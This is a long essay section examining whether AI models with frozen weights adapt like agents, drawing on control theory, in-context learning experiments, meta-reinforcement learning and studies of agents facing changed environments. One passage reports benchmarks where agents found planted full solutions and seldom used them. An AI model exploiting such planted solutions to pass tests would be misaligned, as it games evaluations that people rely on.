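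Control engineers distinguished the two routes in the 1960s. According to *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from that period, an open-loop adaptive controller identifies its type of environment and selects a control policy to match. A closed-loop adaptive controller measures how well its present and past policies have performed and uses the results to select the next one. Open-loop adaptation responds quickly to changes the designer expected, but depends on identifying the environment correctly. Closed-loop adaptation is slower but can correct a mistake.

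A false message can distinguish a model that relies only on announcements from one that also learns from its results. Suppose the keeper announces that the cheese has moved to the left but leaves it where it was. The first model keeps going left for the rest of the game and finds cheese 30% of the time, while the second goes left at first and then switches back. People believe false messages too, so being misled is no reason to ignore how a model responds to announcements. But a model that is told about a change doesn't have to detect it, so the experiment shows less about the model.

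The article describes a test much like the electrician's crossed wires. Reversing the sign of the input to a simple servo, a device that moves to reduce an error, makes it oscillate because its corrections now increase the error. A human operator in the same position reverses the direction of control in less than half a second.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that a frozen model can be an agent is this:

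1. A system meets the adaptation criterion if its rule for choosing within an episode would change, given suitable experience or information, when its actions came to have different effects.
2. For a frozen model in use, that rule is π_c.
3. For some frozen models, π_c does change when the effects of actions change and the context reflects it.
4. For some of these models, the change is for the sake of an outcome, so it disappears when actions no longer affect that outcome.

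If all four are true, some frozen models meet the criterion.

Premise 1 is a claim about what Kenton and colleagues mean, and the bandit algorithm is good evidence for it. In the paper's worked example, that algorithm has agency of its own. If the policy were whatever training produces, and only retraining counted as changing it, the bandit algorithm would have no agency of its own either.

Premise 2 depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The harness, not the model, keeps the record, so someone who draws the boundary around the weights will count the record as part of the environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person depending on the activity. For a language model that acts over many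 steps, it seems natural to include the record, because nothing else carries the effects of one step to the next. The conclusion then applies to the running system, not to the weights by themselves.

Premise 3 has to be checked by experiment, and the answer can differ from one change to another, as it did for the tool-using models Lv and colleagues tested.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. A model that simply goes to whatever place the prompt mentions satisfies premise 3 whenever the keeper tells the truth, but it fails premise 4. The ten-trial program satisfies both premises, but we can't assume that a language model does without testing it.

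### Thermostats

A thermostat does not qualify, even though it gives different outputs after different inputs. Its rule is "on below 20, off above" regardless of past readings, so its π_c is the same for every c. It therefore keeps the same rule when its heater is reversed, whereas the chatbot with the crossed wires switched to "down".

That isn't quite enough, because we can redescribe the thermostat. *Adaptive Control Theory* points out that even a simple servo becomes adaptive if we treat each fixed output as a policy. A thermostat would then have two policies, "always on" and "always off", and switch between them all day. If the heater's effect were reversed, the thermostat would settle on "always on", so on this description its policy changes.

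The thermostat still fails the test with the carried mouse. If the heater is disconnected so that the commands have no effect, the thermostat will keep sending the command for heat whenever the room is cold, because its response never depended on what its commands did. A chatbot would fail in the same way if it kept sending "up" when its context showed that the heater was disconnected.

### A very large table

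The ten-trial program could be replaced by a lookup table, which looks much less like an agent. Each trial in the record involves a choice, a position and either cheese or no cheese, which makes eight possibilities, so ten trials give 8¹⁰ possible records, a little over a billion. The table would list every record with the program's next move beside it ("left", "right" or "toss a coin"). It would give the same answers as the program under every intervention, so it would pass the same tests.

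The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a table to argue that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. His machine stores every possible hour of typed conversation in which one side responds sensibly. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He held that two systems can behave identically, and would do so on any other inputs, while only one is intelligent. If the same is true of agency, no experiment on inputs and outputs can establish that something is an agent.

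McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program. If cognitive science produces a computational model of a mind, automatic rules could convert it into a table without people acting out the conversations. McDermott thinks we should then grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also replies to Block, but argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

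The causal definition can accept that the printed table passes. Someone who wants to know whether a system will find another way to the cheese after a change has as much reason to care about a table that does so as about a planner that does. But the table has no entry for a record of eleven trials, while the program's one-line rule works for any number. McDermott notes a similar limit in Block's machine, which needs a fixed time limit because a simple table wouldn't be adequate without one. If a fourth square is added, the mouse table is useless until someone prints another. So a table can meet the criterion for the changes its makers foresaw and fail it for the rest. The same could be true of a language model that memorised suitable responses during training, which is a good reason to test models on changes they are unlikely to have met.

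### Fixed functions and fixed physics

A system can adapt even if a fixed function describes its behavior. Let F be the function that takes a person's state at birth and everything that has since reached them from outside, and gives the probability of what they do next. F is as fixed as π_w, because the laws of physics don't change when a person learns something. If having a fixed function ruled out adaptation, humans couldn't adapt either, yet Kenton and colleagues treat humans as the clearest case of agents.

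Learning physically alters a brain, whereas the model's weights stay the same, but this is a difference in where the system keeps what it has learned. Someone who can't form new memories might rely on a notebook. If they read in it that a bridge has closed and take another road, they have adapted to the closure. *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes the related point that an adaptive system may solve the same problem differently at different times because of its experience, even though its designers specified every computation, since they did so at a level above the problems themselves.

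A person who keeps a notebook also has a brain that goes on changing for decades. The frozen model's context has limited room, and training fixed the range of policies that any context can bring out. The model still adapts, but more narrowly and less durably than the person does.

Someone might still suspect that the model had a single policy suited to both worlds all along. *Adaptive Control Theory* takes this seriously and says that such a system may be "just a very good, but static, controller". The article's remedy is to choose two tasks that no system can be ready for at once. The two cheese worlds are such a pair if the player gets no hint before the first trial. A player that goes right with probability r succeeds with probability

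0.30 + 0.40r when the cheese is usually on the right, and

0.70 − 0.40r when it is usually on the left.

The average is 0.50 for any value of r. With its ten recorded trials, the program averages 0.66. Only its use of the record can account for the difference. One can still call its rule a single static policy, but the adaptation criterion is about the improvement, which remains under that description.

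### Changes in the middle of an episode

*Discovering Agents* treats a policy as fixed within an episode and lets it change only between episodes. The reader who found it odd to count a thermostat and its creation process as one agent also thought this a dangerous simplification for agents that can reflect and plan their own policies. A person can give up a whole way of acting after a single event, and other people who know this will take it into account. On this view, the causal graph should have arrows running directly from events to the policy.

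Language models fit this description well, because one line of text can affect everything that follows. The same facts about the office chatbot can be described in two ways. If each command is an episode, its policy changed when the thermometer read 16. If the whole request is one episode, it may have had a single policy from the start, "send 'up', and if the room gets colder twice, send 'down'".

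The first algorithm in the paper stops with an error if an object-level variable affects the mechanism of another, so it can't handle the critic's arrows. But the appendix on the bandit algorithm starts with such arrows, from the arm and reward of round 1 to the policy of round 2, and then removes them. One author has said that this appendix deserved more emphasis, because it gives a natural division of the variables to anyone who knows the object-level variables of a repeated game.

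That helps when there is a repeated game. A model that repairs one code repository over two hundred steps isn't in a repeated game, so the experimenter has to decide where an episode begins. But frozen weights make π_c easier to measure, because the experimenter can restart the model from the same context many times. They can estimate π_c at any step without waiting for the behaviour to settle, and the measurement doesn't change the model.

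The timing of a change matters too. Suppose the program has tried each side a hundred times under the original odds, with 70 successes on the right and 30 on the left, and only then does the keeper move the cheese. The program goes right, where it now succeeds 30% of the time. After n more trials, its expected success rate on the right is

(70 + 0.3n) / (100 + n) = 0.30 + 40 / (100 + n),

which never drops to the 0.30 on record for the left. Only a long run of bad luck would make it try the left again. The same program meets the criterion if the change comes before its record begins and, for practical purposes, fails if the change comes afterwards.

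Abel and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in 2023 with two learning programs in a grid world that switched at random among ten versions. The program that gave new experience less and less weight earned less reward, on average over 250 runs, than the one that kept the weight constant. Since Kenton and colleagues define a mechanism intervention as one that holds in every episode, a system that has since lost the ability to adapt can still pass their test. Conditions will often change after a deployed model has accumulated a long record of the old ones, so experimenters should test that case separately.

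### Does it all depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments: where the system ends, what makes it the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. On adaptation, they follow the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. A policy that maps each situation to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adaptation requires the same input to bring a different action.

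They also rely on a theorem from the 2023 paper. It uses a basis, which is a set of simpler policies, and a learning rule σ that picks one member of the basis after each history. An agent λ switches among the members of the basis if

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that can occur. Here σ(h) is the policy picked after h, and σ(h)(h) is what that policy then does. The theorem says that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that don't contain the agent but from which some learning rule can reproduce it.

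The always-right mouse illustrates the proof. Suppose the possible histories are numbered, and one base policy goes right after even-numbered histories and left after odd-numbered ones, while another does the reverse. A mouse that always goes right then switches between the two forever. Adding more base policies, each matching the mouse on a different share of the histories, gives as many bases as one likes. Conversely, an agent that is itself in the basis never needs to switch. In the terms that *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) takes from this work, an agent stops learning once it permanently adopts one of the base behaviours.

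The two readings of "policy" correspond to two choices of basis. If each possible setting of a network's weights is a base policy, a frozen model always has the same one. If the base policies are instead ways of choosing within an episode, σ(h) is the context-induced policy, and it can change with every line of the record.

Abel and colleagues argued in 2023 that the question is still meaningful, even though anyone can get the answer they want by choosing a basis. They conjecture that any definition of learning must rest on some arbitrary choice of reference object. In practice, they note, the choice is seldom arbitrary, because designers have good reasons for picking an architecture and a way of updating it. *Adaptive Control Theory* took much the same view decades earlier. It held that whether a controller is adaptive depends on one's point of view, but that once people agree on a point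 of view, well-defined procedures determine how adaptive the controller is.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the choice of frame changes the labels but does little harm. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and a factory builds it. If a modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead leaves out correctness, the blueprint is a decision that aims at a certain kind of thermometer. These descriptions are compatible, and in each of them somebody is trying to produce a particular result. Abel and colleagues go further in 2025 and argue that for some systems, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. Their argument is philosophical, and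 they leave a formal proof to later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

For a frozen model, the choice of basis depends mostly on the purpose of the question. The odd-and-even basis is mathematically valid, but it is no help in predicting what the mouse will do if the cheese moves. The basis of weight settings is useful for checking whether the developers have altered a model since its last evaluation, but not for predicting whether the model will look for a new route when the old one stops working, since the weights are the same either way. That prediction requires specifying where the system ends, where an episode ends and which outcome is at stake, and then observing what happens to π_c.

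## Whether in-context learning follows changed facts

A frozen model's context-induced policy can change with anything in the context, including features that have nothing to do with the world, such as when a question typed in capitals gets an answer in capitals. The adaptation criterion requires a response to facts. If the heating commands now work in reverse, the model should act differently for that reason, and return to its earlier behaviour once someone fixes the wires. In the simplest experiments on this, which involve no actions or rewards, researchers give a model labelled examples, change which label goes with which example, and check whether its answers change too.

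### Random labels and flipped labels

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and a seventeenth unmarked. A model that labels the last review correctly may have learned from the examples which reviews get which label, or it may only have picked up that the task is to sort reviews by sentiment, which it could already do after training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities by labelling the examples at random. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets. Random labels generally lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups, so the models were using the examples, but mainly for the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. Min and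 colleagues concluded that the models weren't learning new tasks from their prompts, if learning means capturing the pairing of inputs and labels.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows facts, though, because they contain no consistent fact. A person might reasonably decide that the labeller was careless and ignore them. Flipped labels do follow a consistent rule, with every good review labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". If a model follows this rule perfectly, its accuracy against the ordinary labels will drop from a to 1 − a.

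Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models followed flipped labels more closely. When they flipped all the labels in the prompt's examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Google's PaLM fell to 31%, the largest GPT-3 model fell only to chance, and small models barely changed their answers. PaLM's instruction-tuned versions, further trained to follow written instructions, never fell below chance, although they were better than plain PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had apparently strengthened the models' reliance on what words ordinarily mean.

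Later results are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't remap the meanings of labels, but the figures support a milder conclusion. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong label 7.5% of the time after eight ordinary examples and 52.6% of the time after eight flipped ones. That is a large change in its context-induced policy, though only about halfway to a full reversal. The effect also grew with the number of examples, and eight is few compared with the sixteen per label that Wei and colleagues had used.

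In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that tested their understanding of the context, so model size can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task and the amount of evidence in the prompt also seem to matter.

### Working out which task is at hand

One explanation of these results treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that a network can't predict a document well without inferring what kind of document it is. Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". If θ stands for the possible hidden tasks, which they call concepts, then

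P(next word | prompt) = Σ_θ P(next word | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt).

Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", with starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and each example is nine times as probable under the first. After n examples, the odds in favour of nationality are 0.25 × 9ⁿ, which gives it a probability of 0.69 after one example and 0.95 after two. If "Polish" has probability 0.9 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the occupation concept, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from 0.26 with no examples to 0.86 with two. In the general proof, the weight of a wrong concept shrinks roughly as exp(nr), where r is negative (here r = −ln 9, about −2.2). The proof holds only if the right concept is among those that generated the training data and differs enough from the others.

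On this account, a model is slow to accept flipped labels because hardly any training text uses words that way. If a concept starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each example favours it nine to one, its probability passes one half at the fifth example. With less informative examples, this takes longer. Real models fit the account only loosely. Krishna Kumar cites work in which in-context learning violated the consistency that exact Bayesian inference requires, and other researchers compare in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training.

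Inference of this kind can be perfect without the model pursuing anything. Suppose a model reads a record of ten trials in the mouse's world, where one side yields cheese 70% of the time and the other 30%. The mouse in the record went right every time and found cheese three times. If either side was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the odds are now (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that it is the left. Let θ cover both the usual place of the cheese and the habits of this mouse. There are then two things a model could do with what it has inferred:

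- **Predict the next move:** P(a | record) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) · P(θ | record)
- **Choose a move:** take the a with the highest Σ_θ P(cheese | do(a), θ) · P(θ | record)

If the mouse's habits are unrelated to the cheese, and every tendency to go right was equally likely at the start, the predictor writes "right" with probability 11/12. The chooser goes left, where the chance of finding cheese is 69%, compared with 31% on the right. Both have the same information about the cheese, but only the chooser compares what would happen after each action. If the same mouse had found cheese seven times, the chooser would have gone right, while the predictor's probabilities would have stayed the same.

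The difference shrinks if the training text contains many players who change sides when they lose. A model that only predicts what such a player would do will also write "left". So it matters how well a system that imitates goal-directed behaviour performs once the facts differ from anything in its training data.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, an early study of this question, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to imitate an expert program's actions, without rewards. The program acted in a world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from episode to episode. In each episode, it first set each variable in turn and recorded the effects. A cue then named one variable to maximise, and the program made the intervention that would raise it most.

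Training also left out any case in which D affected E, directly or through other variables. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its experiments, found the link, and used it when the cue named E, earning close to the best possible reward. Simpler methods, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of the target or relying on correlations, could also have earned some reward. But the network's choices matched the optimal policy significantly better than they matched any of four such methods.

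This result comes close to meeting the adaptation criterion, because the new link was a rule that held throughout the episode, and the network discovered it by acting and used it in later choices. In a follow-up with ten variables, of which a cue marked five as relevant, the network experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen marked in training. This suggests that it had not just copied a fixed routine of trying A, B, C, D and E in order. The worlds were still very small, and their causal links never formed loops.

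Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In a text version of a laboratory game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to find out by experiment which of the three mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the properties. Chinchilla could extend the method to the third only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

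These results bear on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's objection that a system fitted to observed data can learn associations but can't reason about interventions. Lampinen and colleagues reply that text isn't purely observational. A scientific paper or an account of someone debugging a program describes interventions and their results, and these remain interventions when somebody else reads about them. The reply works for strategies, because a model can learn how to experiment from text, but the model still has to carry out the experiment to learn anything about a world that no text describes.

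### Facts that a model encodes but does not use

The explanations in Chinchilla's prompt showed it how to use what it found. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to infer a structure and then use it for something new. They arranged 16 or 25 words on a grid or along a line. For a grid, the context contained a long random walk in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. For a line, it contained many pairs of neighbouring words. Because the words were otherwise unrelated, a model could learn the arrangement only from the context.

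Inside a network, each word has a vector, a list of numbers that the model computes from the word and its context. Lepori and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word over a stretch of the walk and calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbouring words have similar vectors. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, E generally fell as the walk grew longer, so the models were encoding the map. There were two tests of whether they could use it.

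The models reliably continued a walk with a valid neighbour when it was at the start of their own reply, but struggled when the same kind of walk was in the user's message, even though only a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models' vectors encoded the map about equally well in both cases.

**Applying a rule.** After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go two cells down", without stating it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 16-word grid, the four models got about 40% right for one-step and two-step rules. Guessing a random neighbour gives 33% on the one-step rule, so part of that score may be luck. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. The models could learn the rule and encode the map, but they seldom managed to apply the rule to that map.

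Lepori and colleagues gave the second test to four 2025 models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Many of these did much better, especially on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were near perfect when given the coordinates. Without the coordinates, they could usually describe the grid when asked, though a description counted as correct if it just mentioned the right size. Limiting the written reasoning often hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but removing it sometimes improved Gemini 2.5 Flash.

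Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it plays no causal role in a response. Finding the new fact in a model's vectors shows that the model has encoded it, but doesn't establish that the model has adapted, because the adaptation criterion concerns the policy, which may not have changed.

### Rules that change partway

In all these tests, the facts stay the same throughout the context, but a deployed model may have a long record of how things used to work. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game that psychologists use with children, in which a box lights up when the right objects are on it. At first, the box lights up only when objects A and B are on it together. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without notice, and object C alone turns it on. The player has to say which rule applies.

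Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 110 games with only a description of the task. In 81 of them it kept experimenting long enough to see evidence from after the rule changed, and in 79 of those it gave the correct new rule. In another 12 it stopped just as the rule changed and gave the old one. With a harder new rule, which required three objects at once, it was right in 80% of the games where it had seen new evidence. The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, were testing software meant to improve on the plain model. The plain model's 79 correct answers out of 81 are hard to reconcile with their description of current systems as unable to revise their whole set of hypotheses.

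The box game mainly tests inference, since the player's task is to name the rule. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, make decisions in invented cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined how useful each of four actions was in each case. The models could also make up cases and see what every action would yield. Partway through, the rule changed so that one factor was replaced by another and a third had the opposite effect.

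Six of the models had learned enough before the change for a loss to be measurable. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, their scores fell by 26.9 points on average at the change and finished 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The models had the most trouble with reversals. In 17.7% of episodes, a model identified which factor had been replaced but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. This result is awkward for the adaptation criterion because a reversed effect, like the electrician's crossed wires, is the clearest case of an action that now influences the world differently. The models also received scores for their choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate learning from facts alone. But a lack of evidence was clearly part of the problem, since average performance rose by 9.4 points when the context kept the details of past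 cases.

The software around a model can supply some of what the model lacks. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to get through a locked door in a small grid world. One of three keys worked, and the working key changed after 20 of 40 episodes. The full system tested explicit rules and dropped any that failed, and its success returned to the earlier level after the switch. Versions without the experiments or without the learned rules never improved on their starting assumptions. The adaptation came from the model and its software together.

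### From knowing about a change to acting on it

A model may fail after a change because it hasn't detected the change, or because it continues with its old approach despite having detected it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, which studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and identified a condition each solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment so that the condition no longer held. The instructions and the test of success stayed the same, and each task could still be solved.

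On one of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Some fall was inevitable, because the researchers had kept only changes that defeated the original solution. The more informative comparison is with a third version, in which the instructions disclosed the change but didn't say what to do about it. With P for the success rate in each version, the share of the loss recovered is

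(P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed),

which averaged 71.7%. More than a quarter of the loss therefore remained even when the models knew exactly what had changed.

When the change was undisclosed, models also sometimes noticed it but failed to revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, since the researchers built the tasks from its solutions and used a judge based on the same model to label the stages. Even so, a 30-point gap in revision between models that recognise the change equally often is good evidence that recognising and revising are separate abilities.

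Training can make a model more likely to change course in response to its context. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 8B on the same number of tasks, one on original tasks only and the other on a mix of original and altered versions. On new altered tasks, the copy trained only on original tasks succeeded 11.1% of the time, and the copy trained on the mix succeeded 29.5% of the time. The two copies had similar results on new original tasks. Both copies' weights were fixed during the test, so their training had already determined how readily each would adapt.

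*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme gap between what agents see and what they act on. On one benchmark, agents found complete solutions planted in their environment in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. On another, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but they exploited it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. But a model might also ignore a planted solution because using it looks like cheating, and that would be a sensible response to what it has seen.

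The altered tasks of Singh and colleagues mostly avoid this ambiguity, because adapting to a read-only folder is a legitimate part of the task. But they don't show why a successful model adapts. It may restore write access because the task can't succeed otherwise, or because it tends to repair any read-only folder it encounters. An experimenter could test this by making the same folder read-only in a task that doesn't need it and checking whether the model still restores write access.

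## Networks trained to learn from reward within their context

Ordinary language models learn from their context as a by-product of learning to predict text. Researchers have also trained networks specifically to learn in context. They give a network a series of unfamiliar tasks and adjust its weights according to how much reward it earns while working out each one. These networks are the clearest candidates for agents with frozen weights, because training selects them for changing their behaviour when the actions that earn reward change.

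### Two loops

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published much the same design in the same month. Both groups used a recurrent network, which takes in one step of experience at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The input at each step includes the network's last action and the reward it earned. The hidden state can therefore hold a running record of what has worked, much as the context does for a language model. Training goes like this:

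1. Pick a task at random, such as a slot machine with new payout rates, and clear the hidden state.
2. Let the network work on that task for a whole session, which may contain many episodes. The weights stay fixed, but the hidden state carries over from episode to episode.
3. Adjust the weights with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that sessions earn more reward in total.
4. Go back to step 1.

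Step 2 is the fast inner loop, in which the network learns one task. The other steps make up the slow outer loop, in which the network gets better at learning tasks. Only the inner loop continues after training ends. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network went through 20,000 slot machines in the outer loop and had 100 pulls on each in the inner loop.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit in the network's objective, because what the network finds out early can raise its reward for the rest of the session.

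Wang and colleagues tested this with a machine on which information has a price. Of its eleven arms, nine paid 1 and one paid 5. The eleventh paid a tenth of the good arm's number, so a payout of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the one to pull. A session lasted five pulls. The eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average and a random choice among the others pays 1.4, so a player who looked only one pull ahead would never touch the eleventh. But pulling it once and then the good arm four times earns

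0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55,

while trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5 earns 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm from then on. On their other slot machines, removing the reward from the network's input brought it down to chance, so it needed the record of rewards to do well.

Duan and colleagues compared their network with strategies that people had designed for slot machines. With five arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 78.7 on average. Random pulls earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a method close to the best possible, earned 78.3. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. A network of the same design caught up when they trained it to imitate the Gittins index, which suggests that the outer loop's training algorithm had limited performance, not the network's design.

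### Copying a learner

In algorithm distillation, a network picks up a way of learning purely by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Take an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by changing weights, and train it from scratch on each of many tasks.
2. Save every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episode to the last skilled one. This record is a learning history.
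3. Cut out stretches that span several episodes, and train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
4. Freeze the transformer and put it into a new task with an empty context, which then fills up with its own actions and rewards.

In step 3, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

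where aₜ is the learner's action at step t, oₜ is what the learner observed then, and hₜ₋₁ is the history up to that point. Rewards appear only inside the history, and the transformer gets no credit for earning any.

Whole histories matter because the learner improves over the course of them. To predict the learner's next action well, the transformer has to infer from the history how good the learner has become and how it will improve next. Laskin and colleagues checked this by removing the improvement from the data. They used a game called Dark Room, in which a player who knows only its own position on a grid must find an invisible goal. A transformer trained only on data from experts that were already fully trained failed to learn new goals, because experts walk straight to the goal and never demonstrate a search. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes.

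The two kinds of training also give different results when the context starts with mediocre play by another policy. The transformer trained on experts improved slightly and then stayed at about that level, much as a model would if it expected past behavior to continue. The one trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. When Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on only every tenth episode of each history, it learned in far fewer episodes than the algorithm it imitated.

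Learning in context on new tasks depends on having enough training tasks. A harder version of the game, with an invisible key and an invisible door, has 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer tasks showed no learning on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best had trained on more than a thousand. The same method can therefore produce a network that learns in context or one that doesn't, and telling them apart requires testing them on an unfamiliar task.

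Researchers in this field use "policy" in both of the senses that matter for the causal definition. Wang and colleagues use it for the whole function, π_w, which they say is "fixed" after training, although it adapts to new tasks because it depends on the history. Laskin and colleagues call a function of long histories an algorithm, and say that this algorithm improves its policy, which is the context-induced π_c. For language models, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also defines an online learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to action probabilities.

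### Reversing the best arms

One of the experiments by Laskin and colleagues comes close to the one that the adaptation criterion asks for. They used slot machines with ten arms and sessions of 100 pulls. During training, the reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. In the test, it was under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The learning histories came from a standard method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which pulls the arm with the highest value of

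average payout so far + a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls.

The distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed machines. A network trained with RL² learned machines like those it was trained on, but not the reversed ones.

In terms of the causal definition, the experimenters changed Ũ, the rule that links actions to payouts, for the whole session. The transformer's weights stayed the same, and its only evidence of the change was the results of its own actions. Its context-induced policy still came to favour arms that had rarely been the best in training. By contrast, the small frozen network in the mouse's world kept going to the right after the cheese had moved.

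The reversal tests only part of the criterion. An experimenter would also have to cut the link between arms and payouts, by paying out at random regardless of which arm the player pulls, and check that the preference disappears. UCB would pass, because on average it would favour no arm, and a faithful copy of UCB should pass too.

The transformer only executes a strategy that training stored in its weights, as a sceptic might object, but its success after the reversal limits what that strategy can be. If it were "pull the odd arms", the transformer would have failed. The strategy must be closer to "try the arms and stay with the one that gives reward", and a system that follows this rule in a changed environment meets the criterion. The objection has more force against the RL² network, whose outer loop had rewarded it for relying on the odd arms. The transformer learned from UCB, which has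 no built-in preference for odd numbers, so its training suited this test better. Both networks had seen good even arms about 5% of the time in training. The transformer adapted despite a strong bias towards odd arms in its training, but the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a kind of change that was absent from that training.

### Commands with new effects

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed what a decision-pretrained transformer's commands did, much as the electrician did by crossing the heating wires. They kept the goal of Dark Room in one corner but shuffled the five commands, so that "left" might mean "up". For 20 arrangements new to the transformer, they gave it a record of 100 moves, and it worked out the best policy every time. When it had to collect the record itself, it played nearly optimally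 as soon as it had identified the arrangement.

This transformer learns from a different target. Its training examples pair a record of play with the best action for that task, whatever the recorded player did. Somebody has to know the best action during training, or get a good approximation from another trained system. If D is the record and τ stands for the possible tasks, a perfectly trained transformer chooses action a in situation s with probability

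P(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · P(a is best in s | τ).

Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, a transformer trained to predict the best action performs posterior sampling, a known method that picks a task at random, weighted by how probable each task is given the record, and then acts as if that task were the real one. Given the record of the mouse that kept going right and found cheese only three times in ten, such a transformer would go left 97% of the time, whereas a model that only predicted the mouse would probably write "right". Both models are trained to predict, but the first chooses between actions because it is trained to predict the best one.

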